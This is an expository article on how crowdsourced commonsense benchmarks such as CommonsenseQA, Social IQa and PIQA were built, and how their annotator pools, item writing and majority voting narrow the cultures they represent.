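# Cultural and demographic narrowness in crowdsourced commonsense benchmarks

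## What a commonsense benchmark is and how culture enters it

A commonsense benchmark is a fixed set of questions about everyday life, with recorded answers, that researchers use to score artificial intelligence (AI) systems. The questions cover things people rarely study, such as where a spare pillowcase goes or why someone might put flowers in a room with dirty gym socks. *Watson & Holmes* (2026), a comparison of human and machine reasoning, gives three standard examples. CommonsenseQA has about 12,000 multiple-choice questions, PIQA has 21,000 questions on everyday physical tasks and objects, and in HellaSwag the system picks the most plausible sentence to complete a paragraph. *Exploring and Analyzing Machine Commonsense Benchmarks* (Santos, Gordon and colleagues, 2020) describes how developers train and test models on such sets and then enter them on public leaderboards. The scores therefore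 influence which models people build and praise.

In ordinary speech common sense means good judgement, but AI researchers use the term for something closer to a stock of knowledge. Hugo Liu and Push Singh, who presented a large database of everyday facts called ConceptNet in 2004, described it as the "basic facts and understandings possessed by most people". Their examples include that lemons are sour and that a person opening a door usually turns the doorknob first. The second holds only where doors have knobs. Douglas Lenat, whose Cyc project tried to write such facts down by hand, pointed out in 1995 that stating them aloud would confuse or insult the listener, and that even children's encyclopedias are unlikely to print them. *What Really is Commonsense Knowledge?* (Do, Li and colleagues, 2024) collects these definitions. Because hardly anyone writes this knowledge down, almost every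 commonsense dataset is made by asking people for it.

The same survey found that most papers introducing a commonsense dataset give no defining feature of common sense, and that nearly all of them rely on Liu and Singh. Three postgraduate researchers sorted 100 randomly chosen CommonsenseQA questions and judged that about 27 (plus or minus nine) needed the kind of knowledge found in reference works. The phrase "most people" has received even less scrutiny. In *FORK*, a small test set about food customs, Palta and Rudinger (2023) ask directly who counts as "most people".

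### The path of one item

*CommonsenseQA* (Talmor, Herzig and colleagues, 2018) documents each step in making the benchmark of the same name. A test item, which cognitive scientists call a stimulus, is one question with its answer options. One item asks where on a river a person can hold a cup upright and catch water on a sunny day. The options are waterfall, bridge, valley, pebble and mountain. Waterfall is the gold label, the answer that the makers recorded as correct. The other four are distractors, options meant to be wrong but tempting.

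The item began in ConceptNet, which stores facts as pairs of concepts joined by a relation. Talmor and colleagues removed facts with very general relations or non-English concepts, leaving 236,208. From these they took "river" and three things that ConceptNet places at a river, a waterfall, a bridge and a valley. They gave the set to a crowd worker, someone who does small paid tasks through an online platform, in this case Amazon Mechanical Turk. The worker wrote three questions, each with a different one of the three concepts as its only right answer. For each question, the worker added two more wrong answers, one from ConceptNet and one that the worker made up, which had to look plausible but be easy for a human to dismiss.

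A separate group of workers then checked the questions by answering them or marking them as unanswerable. Two workers saw each question, and it was kept if at least one of them picked the gold label. This step removed 15% of the questions. The final dataset contains 12,247 of the 16,242 questions that workers had written, at a cost of 33 cents per question.

A system's accuracy is the share of questions on which it picks the gold label, and random guessing among five options gets 20%. BERT-large, a language model Google released in 2018, reached 55.9% that year. For comparison, Talmor and colleagues gave 100 of the questions to new workers on the same platform, five per question. The answer that most of the five chose matched the gold label 88.9% of the time, so it differed on roughly one question in nine.

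People shape an item at three points along this path, and at each of them the habits of a particular place can get in.

The people who contribute to a benchmark choose the situations it covers. In CommonsenseQA the gold label always comes from ConceptNet, so the possible answers are limited to what ConceptNet's contributors thought worth recording. One question asks where a person buying pork chops at a corner shop might be. The gold label is Iowa, and "town" is a distractor. Another asks which geographic area a lizard is likely to be in, and the answer is West Texas. Talmor and colleagues discuss both questions as hard cases for BERT-large, the first because of its level of detail and the second because it requires a fact. Both answers are also American, though neither question names a country. For most people in the world who buy pork chops, "town" is the better answer.

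Whoever writes an item decides which answers are right and wrong, and a distractor that seems absurd in the writer's home town may be normal elsewhere. Palta and Rudinger give the example of soup, which people drink before the main dish in the United States and after it in China. If a writer makes the American answer the gold label and the Chinese one a distractor, a Chinese respondent who answers from experience gets no credit. In CommonsenseQA, ten of the 122 question writers wrote more than 85% of the questions. The people who wrote items for PIQA and for Social IQa, a benchmark on social situations, made similar choices, and *LLMs as Cultural Archives* (2026) places both benchmarks in an early, mostly English body of work that reflected universal or Western-centric views.

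Crowd workers also decide which items to keep. They can catch a question that puzzles them, but not one that seems obvious to them and strange to people in another country, because nobody from that country is among the checkers. CommonsenseQA filtered the writers too, accepting only those who had at least 75% of their questions pass the check. This guards against careless work, but it would have excluded a careful writer whose idea of the obvious differed from the checkers'.

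### The restaurant script

The problem is older than crowd work. In the 1970s AI researchers wrote down everyday knowledge themselves, and the best-known result is the restaurant script. *Scripts, Plans and Knowledge* (Schank and Abelson, 1975) introduced the script as a way to represent what a person knows about a mundane situation, and described SAM, a program that used scripts to understand text. Schank's *Using Knowledge to Understand* laid out the restaurant script from the customer's side in four scenes: entering, ordering, eating and exiting. In the last scene the customer asks for the check, tips the waitress, pays the cashier and leaves.

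Such a script lets a program fill in what a story leaves out. If a story says only that John went into a restaurant and ordered a hamburger, the program can add that he sat down and that he tipped. Palta and Rudinger use the tip to illustrate unintended cultural bias. Restaurant customers in many countries outside the United States do not customarily tip, so there the program would add an event that never happened.

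Schank's theory did allow for other kinds of restaurants. He treated only the eating and the payment as crucial, let everything else vary, and remarked that people unfamiliar with a situation cannot be expected to have a script for it. But none of the variations he listed concerned how people eat out in another country. They were a cafeteria, a maître d' who might expect money, paying the waitress directly, and putting the meal on one's bill.

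Psychologists soon tested whether people have such scripts. Bower, Black and Turner (1979), in *Scripts in Memory for Text*, asked 33 Stanford undergraduates to list what people generally do at a fancy restaurant. The students' lists overlapped heavily. Of the 730 actions listed in total, only four were mentioned by just one student, and at least a quarter of the students included leaving a tip. Bower and colleagues were testing what they called the "cultural uniformity" assumption of script theory, and they described the results as reliable "at least with a homogeneous group like Stanford undergraduates". High agreement within one group is weak evidence about any other group, and this also applies to a benchmark whose writers and checkers come from the same place.

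### What makes common sense cultural

Cultural commonsense is everyday knowledge that people share widely within one group but that differs in others, such as tipping customs. Shen, Logeswaran and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Capabilities and Limitations of Large Language Models for Cultural Commonsense*, give the example of red wedding dresses, which are typical in China, India and Vietnam but not in Italy or France. They contrast this with general commonsense, which most people worldwide share, such as the fact that a biological mother is older than her child. Madhusudan, More and colleagues (2026), in *Common to Whom?*, make the same contrast using physical knowledge, such as the fact that objects fall when dropped, which does not vary between groups.

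The definition also has to exclude personal opinion. Nguyen, Watts and Whiting (2025), in *A large-scale evaluation of commonsense knowledge in humans and large language models*, studied ratings that Mechanical Turk workers gave to short statements. Of the 21 people who judged "Eighty percent of success is showing up", 12 agreed with it, so a gold label of "true" or "false" would only record which side the benchmark's maker was on. By contrast, 89% of raters agreed that an accountant is good at mathematics and logic, and every rater thought that most other people would agree.

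That second judgement, about other people, does much to distinguish custom from opinion. A diner can dislike tipping and still know that it is expected. *Challenges and Strategies in Cross-Cultural NLP* (2022) describes a culture as partly defined by common ground, the knowledge that members can assume others have. The gold label of a cultural item is therefore a claim about a group, and it can be right for one group and wrong for another even if nobody made a mistake.

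Drying herbs is a harder case. In *Susu Box or Piggy Bank*, Acquaye, An and Rudinger (2024) built a test with Ghanaian and American volunteers. On the herb item, the Ghanaians leaned towards drying in the sun and the Americans towards a food dehydrator. Both methods are physically able to dry herbs in either country, but part of the difference is also due to weather. In Ask Extension's *Food Oreseevarion* [sic] (2024), an American adviser on food preservation wrote that sun-drying is not feasible in the climate of the northern United States, though it works for some foods in arid parts of the country.

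The two answers also do not divide neatly by nation. Saboe-Wounded Head (2023), writing for South Dakota State University's public advice service, describes Native American elders who teach young people to sun-dry corn and wild berries, and notes that buffalo meat, once dried the same way, is now more often dried in a dehydrator. Sun-drying is not unique to Ghana either. Smithsonian magazine's *This Solar-Powered Dehydrator Could Help Small Farmers Reduce Food Waste* describes baskets of scallops and orange peel drying on the kerbs of Hong Kong.

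Whether the herb item tests cultural commonsense depends on how one reads it. If it is about what local people would normally do, it qualifies as long as the group agrees, whether the custom comes from climate, money or habit. If it is about what would work, both answers are correct, and a benchmark that accepts only one penalises a true answer. Many commonsense questions don't specify which of the two they mean, so a person or system has to guess whether a question is about a group's customs and, if so, which group's.

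### Two kinds of narrowness

An annotator is anyone, paid or volunteer, who writes, answers or checks test items, and the annotator pool is everyone a dataset draws its annotators from. A pool can be geographically narrow, with everyone living in one country or a few, or demographically narrow, with annotators who share an age group, level of schooling, class, religion or political outlook. These problems need different remedies, because hiring older and poorer Americans would not help a researcher learn about Ghana, and hiring Ghanaian university students would still leave out most Ghanaians.

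Nobody can measure either kind of narrowness in CommonsenseQA, because Talmor and colleagues do not report the country, age or education of their 122 writers. The Stanford restaurant study was narrow in both ways, since all of its participants were enrolled in one psychology course. Palta and Rudinger recruited more widely, asking two people each from the United States, China and India to validate their questions, but five of the six were graduate students and the sixth was a professor. Even this small group found differences within countries. The Chinese validators said that some of the practices did not hold in their own regions of China, though they did in others, and the two Indian validators gave the same answer to only about 76% of their questions, differing over tipping.

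Acquaye and colleagues recruited volunteers in Ghana, where the major crowd-work platforms are not accessible, by advertising on social media and writing to institutions. The volunteers were mostly young. The researchers also warn that larger ethnic groups may have dominated the ratings, in which case they would have outvoted good answers from smaller groups, and the majority's answer would have been treated as the Ghanaian one.

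## How two standard datasets were written: Social IQa and PIQA

Social IQa and PIQA took more steps to build than CommonsenseQA. Researchers at the Allen Institute for AI (AI2) and the University of Washington in Seattle developed both, with some funding from the Machine Common Sense programme of DARPA, the US military's research agency. In *Machine Common Sense Concept Paper*, Gunning (2018) suggested building a system to "mimic the general knowledge of an average adult" and testing it on AI2's question sets, including those on social and physical interaction. Gunning did not specify where this adult lives. One of the two sentences Gunning used to illustrate common sense was "I saw the Grand Canyon flying to New York". To understand it, a reader has to know what the Grand Canyon is and that canyons cannot fly.

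### The events behind Social IQa

Social IQa contains 37,588 questions about social situations, each with three options. The situations come from ATOMIC, a database of everyday events and what people expect before and after them. For *ATOMIC*, Sap, Le Bras and colleagues (2018) collected about 24,000 event phrases from stories, blogs, books and the idioms in Wiktionary, and replaced the people in them with "PersonX" and "PersonY". They also replaced an object with a blank, as in "drinks ___ in the morning", if it did not appear often enough with its verb. Foods, festivals and tools that English-language sources seldom mention therefore tended to drop out before any worker saw the list.

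Mechanical Turk workers then answered questions about each event, such as what PersonX needed to do beforehand, what PersonX would want next and how other people would feel. Up to three workers answered each question, each giving up to four answers, which produced 877,108 records. In one record, for "PersonX calls the police", PersonX needs to dial 911, which is the emergency number in the United States and Canada; in Britain it is 999. In another, for "PersonX makes PersonY's coffee", PersonX adds cream and sugar.

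ATOMIC did leave room for other habits. Sap and colleagues treated the workers' answers as a range of likely inferences, so one worker could have written 999 and another 911. Other Mechanical Turk workers checked the answers for 100 events and accepted 86.2% of the answers. Social IQa had to narrow that range to one answer per question, because a multiple-choice benchmark needs a single gold label.

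### From event to question

In *Social IQA*, Sap, Rashkin and colleagues (2019) divided the writing into a series of small Mechanical Turk tasks. In the first task, a worker earned 35 cents for turning an event into a sentence. For example, "PersonX spills ___ all over the floor" became "Alex spilled food all over the floor", with the worker choosing both the name and what was spilled. Other items feature Jordan, Tracy, Addison, Skylar and Austin, names that would seem ordinary to an American reader.

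The choice of name can change a model's answers. In *SODAPOP*, An, Li and colleagues (2022) took 50 Social IQa situations, asked for a description of the person in each, and swapped in 220 names typical of different US ethnic groups. Software wrote new distractors by changing up to three words of the right answer. The researchers then measured how often a BERT model fine-tuned on Social IQa chose distractors containing a given word over the right answer for each name. It chose distractors containing "violent" about 4% more often, in relative terms, with names typical of African American women than with names typical of European American women. For "outgoing" and "funny", the difference was similar in size but in the opposite direction.

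These differences are small but too regular to put down to chance. They do not prove that Social IQa taught the model the association, because BERT had already been trained on a large body of books and Wikipedia, and An and colleagues found that its internal representations of names cluster by gender and ethnicity. The differences also mean that a model's accuracy on questions about Alex and Addison may not carry over to questions about people with other names.

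In the next task, a worker received the sentence and a question such as "What will Alex want to do next?", which software had generated from one of ATOMIC's relations. The worker expanded the sentence into a situation, edited the question if necessary, and wrote two correct answers and two incorrect ones.

People who write wrong answers on purpose tend to leave clues in the wording, which a model can learn without understanding the situation. Sap and colleagues therefore collected two more distractors by a method they call question-switching. They showed workers the same situation with a different question and asked for correct answers. For example, "get ready to eat" is a sensible answer to what Alex needed to do before spilling the food, but a poor answer to what happens next. For the finished item, the researchers took one correct answer at random and the two distractors that it least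 implied.

Question-switching removes some of the writer's guesswork about what counts as absurd, since every distractor is a correct answer to a different question. It also makes the item depend on the order of events, which can vary from place to place. In Schank's restaurant script, the customer pays after eating. Where customers pay at the counter before sitting down, a question-switched item based on that script would have its gold label and distractor reversed.

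The published examples differ in how much local knowledge they need. Two have local settings, but a reader unfamiliar with those settings can still work out the answer. In one, Kai hands back a computer after using it to buy something "off Amazon", and the gold label for what Kai wants next is to wait for the package. In the other, Remy gives her account to Skylar, "the concierge", to check into a hotel, and the gold label is to get the key from Skylar. Most African countries have no Amazon store of their own, and many people have never met a concierge. But the distractors in the hotel item are that Remy will lose her credit card or arrive at a hotel, and a careful reader who has only stayed in family guesthouses can rule out both.

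An item about arm wrestling is more doubtful. Alex beats Aubrey, who is older and stronger, and the question asks how Alex feels. The options are that Alex needs to practise more, is ashamed, or is boastful, and the intended answer is "boastful". BERT-large chose "ashamed", which Sap and colleagues attribute to the model confusing the winner with the loser. Yet in a community where young people are expected to defer to their elders, someone who has just beaten one in public might well feel embarrassed. This is only a conjecture about one item, but 21% of Social IQa's questions ask about emotional reactions, and no physical fact determines the answers to such questions.

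Three workers then chose the right answer to each finished question. For the development and test sets, used to tune and score models, five workers voted in a second round. The researchers kept only questions for which "the correct answer was determined by human majority voting." Finally, a program that analyzes only style removed the easier questions from those two sets.

To get a human score for Social IQa, the researchers gave three new workers 900 questions from the development set and 900 from the test set. The workers scored 87% on the development questions and 84% on the test questions, while BERT-large scored 64.5% on the test set in 2019. The new workers came from the same platform as the writers and voters, so the human score measures how well one sample of the platform's workers agrees with another.

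### PIQA's goals, solutions and tricks

Each PIQA item has a goal and two solutions, one of them correct. For *PIQA*, Bisk, Zellers and colleagues (2020) first asked annotators to come up with a task and a tool on their own. The annotators mostly thought of kitchens and garages, with tools such as forks, knives, hammers and drills. The researchers also wanted the many other objects found in annotators' homes, such as sidewalk chalk and shower curtains. A home with a garage, a drill and sidewalk chalk seems much more typical of suburban America than a flat in Mumbai does.

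To widen the range of objects, PIQA showed each annotator a page from instructables.com, a site where users post instructions for anything from cooking to car repair. The pages came from six categories: costume, outside, craft, home, food and workshop. The annotator glanced at the page for inspiration and then wrote two items, each with a goal, a solution and a "trick", the project's word for a distractor. This did widen the range, but it tied the objects to the interests of people who make things at home for pleasure and write about it in English.

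The researchers asked for subtle tricks, and in roughly 60% of PIQA items the two solutions differ by only one or two words. This makes an unfamiliar object harder to reason around than the hotel in Social IQa. In one item, the goal is to make a hard-shelled taco, and the solutions are to put seasoned beef, cheese and lettuce "onto" the hard shell or "into" it. The gold label is "into", which depends on knowing that the shell is folded. A cook who has never seen one could reasonably picture something flat, like a Mexican tostada, and choose "onto". The physics is the same everywhere, but not everyone has seen the object. The same holds for an item on protecting the nonstick finish of muffin pans, where the answer is paper liners.

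Some PIQA items go beyond physics. Bisk and colleagues describe a category in which both solutions may technically work but one is more convenient. In their example, the goal is to keep every clock in the house accurate. The preferred solution is to replace wind-up clocks with digital ones. In the alternative, one person shouts the time from beside a solar clock while another adjusts the clocks indoors. Few people anywhere would choose the shouting, but with a more reasonable alternative, this kind of item would have the same problem as the herb-drying question in the Ghanaian and American test.

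Other annotators checked the items, and the researchers removed those with low agreement. They report that this "often meant that correct examples were removed" because the examples needed expert knowledge, such as special woodworking terms, which the researchers did not regard as common sense. That is fair for woodworking, but the test was whether other annotators agreed, so an item about a Ghanaian kitchen tool would fail for the same reason in a pool with no Ghanaians. Annotators needed more than 80% on an entry test to take part, and the researchers disqualified those who often disagreed with the rest, much as CommonsenseQA had dropped writers whose questions failed the check too often.

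The last step was an automatic filter called AFLite. The researchers trained BERT-large on 5,000 of the items and used it to turn each remaining item into a list of numbers. They then trained many simple classifiers, each on a random part of the data, to predict the right solution from those numbers alone. The filter removed items whose solutions were too easy to predict, because their wording probably gave the answer away. Its effect on the cultural mix of the items is unknown, but because it only removed items, it could not restore any that the human checkers had rejected.

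PIQA has over 16,000 training items, about 2,000 for development and about 3,000 for testing. People scored 94.9% on the development set, and RoBERTa-large, a 2019 Facebook model and the best at the time, scored 77.1% on the test set. The human score comes from a majority vote among annotators who had scored at least 90% on the entry test, so it describes a group the researchers had already selected for agreement. Global PIQA, a later project, had native speakers write similar items in their own languages.

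### What the papers say about the workers

Both dataset papers describe the tasks in detail but give almost no information about the people who did them. Sap and colleagues name Mechanical Turk as their platform and give the fee for rewriting an event. They note in a footnote that the ability to reason about other people's minds "can be influenced by age, culture, or developmental disorders", but they don't report the age or culture of anyone who wrote or checked a question. Bisk and colleagues report that they paid more than $15 an hour on average and collected the data in English. They never name the platform, though they call their tasks HITs, which is Mechanical Turk's term, and cite pay reports from turkerview.com.

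Similarly, the ATOMIC paper names Mechanical Turk and compares pay of more than $12 an hour with "the federal minimum rate of $8/hour", which suggests that the workers were American. Bhatia and Shwartz (2023), in *GD-COMET*, call them North American and cite the ATOMIC paper, although it gives no country.

They are probably right about most of the workers. Pew Research Center reported that 80% of the Mechanical Turk workers who responded to surveys in early 2016 lived in the United States, 16% in India and 4% elsewhere. It also noted that people who post tasks commonly require workers to live in the United States. *Characterizing the Global Crowd Workforce* (2018) suggests that few workers lived elsewhere because those outside the United States and India could only be paid in Amazon gift cards. These sources do not show whether the tasks for Social IQa and PIQA were restricted by country.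 If they were not, some of the writers and voters may have been Indian.

Surveying the workers would have been cheap. For *Mintaka* (2022), a multilingual question-answering dataset, the researchers invited all 516 Mechanical Turk workers who had written questions to fill in a survey, and 400 replied. At $1.25 each, the replies cost $500. Of those who replied, 72% were aged 25 to 44, 61% had at least a bachelor's degree, and 7% were Black, compared with 13% of the US population. Readers can therefore judge who wrote the questions, at least within the United States.

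### What a majority vote removes

Even without knowing who the workers were, it is possible to calculate what a vote does to a habit that only some of them share. Suppose that an item has two options, X and Y, and that each matches a habit some people follow. A share p of the annotator pool follows X and everyone else follows Y. Each voter answers from their own habit, and the votes are independent, meaning that one person's vote has no influence on another's. The chance that at least three out of five voters choose X is then

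10p³(1 − p)² + 5p⁴(1 − p) + p⁵

where the terms are the chances of exactly three, four and five votes for X. If 90% of the pool follows X, they come to 0.0729, 0.3281 and 0.5905, and X wins 99.1% of the time. If 70% follows X, it wins 83.7% of the time.

The table's last column also shows what happens to a whole dataset, assuming that the writers come from the same pool, that each writer uses their own habit as the gold label, and that the makers drop any item where the vote goes against the writer.

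| Share of pool following X | X wins with three voters | X wins with five voters | Share of surviving items that record Y (five voters) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 97.2% | 99.1% | 0.1% |
| 84% | 93.1% | 96.8% | 0.6% |
| 70% | 78.4% | 83.7% | 7.7% |
| 60% | 64.8% | 68.3% | 23.7% |

A habit that one person in ten follows appears in one item in ten at first and in about one in a thousand at the end. The 84% row corresponds to the 2016 survey figures. If all Indian workers followed a custom and no other workers did, five voters would confirm it about 3% of the time.

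Benchmark makers use majority votes to filter out mistakes. If each voter independently gets 10% of questions wrong, the majority of a five-person panel still gets 99.1% right. But a four-to-one tally looks the same whether the dissenter is a careless worker in Ohio or a careful one in Chennai whose customs differ from the others'. Majority voting therefore removes minority practices along with errors, and adding voters removes more of both.

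Real votes depart from these assumptions, mostly in ways that favour the majority. A worker who follows Y may know that most people follow X, and vote for X because the task is to pick the expected answer. Removing annotators with low agreement, as PIQA did, raises p for every later vote. The votes may also not be independent. In CommonsenseQA ten people wrote most of the questions, and if a similarly small group did much of the voting, the outcome would depend more on those individuals than on the pool of workers.

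Social IQa also has three options, so items can also be lost when no answer wins a majority. If 40% of the pool prefers one answer, 40% another and 20% the last, five voters fail to produce a majority about 31% of the time. The questions that divide a pool most are therefore the most likely to be dropped, and the remaining ones make the pool look more united than it was. Researchers have since collected new labels for Social IQa from larger groups.

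### COMET and the dutch baby

The workers' answers also influence systems trained on the data. Bosselut, Rashkin and colleagues (2019), in *COMET*, took OpenAI's GPT and trained it further on 710,000 ATOMIC records so that it could generate new ones. Given "takes a nap" and the relation "causes", the resulting model should generate something like "have energy". Mechanical Turk workers judged its most likely answers plausible 77.5% of the time, against 86.2% for answers written by people. Since the same platform supplied both the training answers and the judges, a local assumption could pass through the whole process without anyone objecting. The paper marks as plausible the output that a person who eats red meat "gets fat".

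*COMET-ATOMIC 2020* (Hwang, Bhagavatula and colleagues, 2020) enlarged the database to 1.33 million records, about two thirds of them taken directly from ATOMIC. Hwang and colleagues used a six-question test to recruit 173 workers to rate the records' accuracy. A worker who gave one unacceptable answer could still qualify by defending it in writing, which gave people with unusual but sound knowledge a chance that a simple agreement score would not. Workers could also decline to judge unfamiliar records. One record that received no judgement places the Falkland Islands, or Islas Malvinas, in Argentina. Hwang and colleagues class it as too specific, though British and Argentine workers would probably have held firm and opposite views on it.

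Bhatia and Shwartz gave COMET, a model trained on this larger database, the sentence "PersonX eats a dutch baby". A dutch baby is a large baked pancake, but the model evidently took the phrase literally. It generated "to throw up" and "wash the baby" for what PersonX wants afterwards, and "mean" and "disgusting" for how others see PersonX.

The example does not illustrate the North American perspective that Bhatia and Shwartz use it to show, because the dish's current form comes from the United States. German pancakes inspired it, and a café in Seattle, where researchers also built ATOMIC and COMET, made it known in the first half of the twentieth century. The output does show how little information such a model has about a local item that is rare in its data. ATOMIC's frequency rule replaced unusual objects with blanks, so it would have left the same gap for a pancake from Seattle as for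 a dish from Lagos.

Their own model, GD-COMET ("geo-diverse COMET"), adds a stage of training. They first trained the underlying language model on 770,000 statements from CANDLE, a collection of 1.1 million English sentences from the web about 386 cultures, and then trained it on the same enlarged ATOMIC database. For the dutch baby, GD-COMET generated "a full stomach" and "to have a snack". CANDLE contains a sentence explaining that a dutch baby is a German pancake. If that sentence was among the 770,000, the model had in effect been trained on the answer.

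Two graduate students from each of five countries rated the output of both models from 0 to 3. GD-COMET scored higher than COMET on cultural relevance for every country, with 2.62 against 2.32 for India and 2.13 against 1.93 for South Korea. Bhatia and Shwartz describe its advantage as consistent. However, the Nigerian raters scored it slightly lower than COMET on avoiding stereotypes, at 1.92 against 1.98. With two raters and 20 input sentences per country, differences of that size mean little, whichever model they favor.

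They also tested whether the added knowledge helps on GD-VCR, a benchmark of multiple-choice questions about stills from films and television in four regions. They trained an image-and-text model on Western films and supplied it with sentences from COMET, from GD-COMET or from neither. The accuracies are percentages averaged over three runs.

| Region of film | Neither | With COMET | With GD-COMET | Humans |
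|---|---|---|---|---|
| West | 65.3 | 66.8 | 69.9 | 91.2 |
| South Asia | 64.9 | 64.3 | 68.2 | 93.0 |
| Africa | 58.2 | 57.7 | 64.8 | 87.9 |
| East Asia | 47.9 | 49.6 | 53.1 | 83.1 |

COMET's sentences helped with Western and East Asian films but not with South Asian and African ones, where accuracy fell by less than a point. GD-COMET's sentences helped with films from every region, and most with African films, where accuracy was seven points higher than with COMET's. The three-point gain on Western films suggests that some of the improvement came from having more knowledge of any kind. The test has only 328 images, and the African ones come mostly from East Africa, so the seven-point gain is weak evidence about Ghana or Nigeria.

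## Who made thirty popular benchmarks: an audit

Many benchmark makers publish as little about their workers as the makers of Social IQa and PIQA did. Kraft, Simon and Schimmler (2025), in *Social Bias in Popular Question-Answering Benchmarks*, read the papers that introduced 30 widely used question-answering benchmarks and recorded what the makers had disclosed about the people involved. They then looked at which people and places appear in the questions of 20 of the datasets.

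The researchers chose the 30 benchmarks in September 2024 by two measures of popularity. They took the 20 most cited question-answering benchmarks that still had an active leaderboard on Papers with Code, a website that listed machine learning datasets. Citations take years to build up, so they also collected reports on 40 popular language models. Half of the models came from the top of Chatbot Arena, which ranks models by users' votes, and half were the most-liked models on Hugging Face, where developers share models. The researchers counted how many reports mentioned each benchmark and added the ten most common ones not already on the list.

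Eleven of the 30 benchmarks are encyclopedic, with questions about notable people, places and events. Nine are scholarly and draw mostly on exams or textbooks, three combine text with images, and seven test common sense. The commonsense benchmarks are CommonsenseQA, Social IQa, PIQA, HellaSwag, WinoGrande, COPA and TruthfulQA. TruthfulQA fits this category only loosely, since it tests whether models repeat popular falsehoods.

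### What the papers disclose

Kraft drew up a list of labels while reading the papers, revised it after a workshop, and turned it into a questionnaire. For each paper, Kraft and one of 12 outside coders each filled in the questionnaire. Their answers agreed well, with an average Cohen's kappa of 0.78, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Kraft and colleagues also report the coders' age range, their countries of origin and roughly how many were women. No benchmark paper gives as much information about its annotators' ages and sexes.

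Human annotators worked on 29 of the 30 benchmarks. For 17 of these, the papers contain no demographic information, and none of the papers reports annotators' age, gender or ethnicity. (An appendix tally shows that one outside coder marked age as reported in one paper, though the main text says that neither coder found age, gender or ethnicity reported.) Four papers report where annotators came from or lived, and all four name the United States, Canada or North America. Half of the benchmarks relied on Mechanical Turk. Researchers at the Allen Institute for AI co-wrote 13 of the 30 papers, and researchers at the University of Washington co-wrote eight. Both counts include Social IQa and PIQA.

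All but one of the benchmarks are entirely in English, and only 12 papers mention the language. Two thirds of the papers use the word "diverse" or "diversity" to describe topics, questions or vocabulary, but none uses either word to describe people.

None of the seven commonsense papers gives any information about its annotators, according to a checklist in the audit's appendix, while four of the 11 encyclopedic papers and five of the nine scholarly ones give some. This is likely because exam questions need experts, whose degrees are worth mentioning, whereas anyone seems qualified to judge common sense. But the answer to a commonsense question, such as one about restaurant manners, may depend on who writes it, unlike the answer to a physics problem.

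The coding misses some details. The checklist records no recruitment criteria for PIQA, although its annotators had to score more than 80% on an entry test.

### What the questions mention

Kraft and colleagues used Wikidata to identify who and what the questions are about. Wikidata is a public database whose entries for people, places and events list properties such as gender, occupation, religion and location. Some datasets, such as TriviaQA, already include Wikipedia article titles that lead to the matching entries. For the others, including the commonsense sets, the researchers used an entity linker, a program that finds names in a text and matches each one to its most likely entry. For the TruthfulQA question "Where is the city of Bielefeld?", the program finds the entry for Bielefeld, which lists the city's coordinates.

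The encyclopedic sets lean heavily towards English-speaking countries. In BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions taken from Google searches, the United States accounts for 56% of the location names and the United Kingdom for 9%. In StrategyQA the shares are 31% and 15%, with Brazil and Japan next at 4% each.

Fifteen datasets had more than 30 religion labels, but only four of them were commonsense datasets. In 14 of the 15, Christianity or Catholicism was among the three most common labels. This is weak evidence of narrowness, because Christianity is the world's largest religion and would probably be in the top three even if the questions represented the world's population proportionally.

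Five commonsense sets made it into this part of the audit, and the linker returned very different amounts for them.

| Commonsense set | Linked entries | With a gender | With a religion | With coordinates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA | 208 | 33 | 8 | 26 |
| TruthfulQA | 644 | 62 | 107 | 289 |
| WinoGrande | 799 | 477 | 63 | 56 |
| Social IQa | 2,142 | 1,755 | 147 | 76 |
| HellaSwag | 3,618 | 309 | 106 | 417 |

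Most of Social IQa's entries have a gender, but this is weaker evidence than it seems because the characters are invented. The Alex who spilled food on the floor is not any Alex in Wikidata. The linker still matched 893 of the set's names to entries for real humans and 365 to fictional ones, so the occupations and religions listed depend on which entry the program picked for a first name. Kraft and colleagues also report that the men in WinoGrande are often athletes and the women often entertainers. WinoGrande's characters are invented too, so this may reflect who gets a Wikidata entry more than what the question writers had in mind.

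A simple word search gives firmer evidence. In CommonsenseQA, 179 questions contain "he", "man" or "his", and 49 contain "she", "woman", "her" or "hers".

The method also cannot count the local knowledge that matters most in a commonsense benchmark. An item can depend on knowing the shape of a hard taco shell, or that customers pay after eating, without naming a person, place or religion. The audit is therefore strong evidence about what benchmark makers disclose and about the content of encyclopedic sets, but much weaker evidence about the content of commonsense ones.

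Kraft and colleagues also wanted to test whether the makers' backgrounds explain the skew in the questions, but too few papers describe the people involved for a statistical test. Other researchers have studied the annotator pools directly.

### Who worked on Mechanical Turk

Difallah, Filatova and Ipeirotis posted a 30-second survey on Mechanical Turk every 15 minutes from March 2015 to July 2017 for *Demographics and Dynamics of Mechanical Turk Workers* (2018). Of the 39,461 workers who replied, 75% were in the United States, 16% in India and 1.1% in Canada. The raw figures overstate the Indian share somewhat, because Indian workers were more likely to take the survey. The mix had changed since 2010, when *Demographics of Mechanical Turk* put the shares at about 50% American and 40% Indian.

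The American share of workers also changed over the day, from a low of about 45% at 10:00 UTC to a high of about 90% at midnight UTC. Midnight UTC is late afternoon in Seattle, so a researcher there who posted tasks before going home would have reached mostly Americans even without a country filter. If all the American workers and nobody else followed some custom, five voters would confirm it 99% of the time at midnight UTC and 41% of the time at 10:00, using the same voting formula as for Social IQa.

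Pew Research Center found that 39% of the task groups posted by academics were open only to workers living in the United States, compared with 16% of those posted by businesses.

Mechanical Turk workers also differed from other Americans. About 60% were born after 1980, compared with 40% of working-age adults in the United States. The median household income of the American workers was around $47,000, against $57,000 nationally, and 12.5% of their households earned more than $100,000, against 26.5% nationally. Difallah and colleagues did not ask about education, but Pew described the typical American worker on the platform as young, educated and using it to supplement other income. Common-sense judgments collected on the platform therefore reflected a fairly young, educated group with relatively few wealthy members.

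### Traces of individual writers

A platform's demographics are weak evidence about a dataset if only a handful of the platform's workers wrote the questions. In *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?*, Geva, Goldberg and Berant (2019) obtained records of who wrote each question in CommonsenseQA and two other datasets. The five most productive writers of CommonsenseQA wrote about 70% of its questions. If those five had been drawn at random from a platform that was 75% American, the chance that all of them were American would be only about 24%.

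Geva and colleagues then trained a language model, BERT-base, to predict which of the top five writers had written a question, or whether someone else had. For CommonsenseQA, its F1 scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.91, where 1 is perfect. So each writer had recognizable habits of wording or subject.

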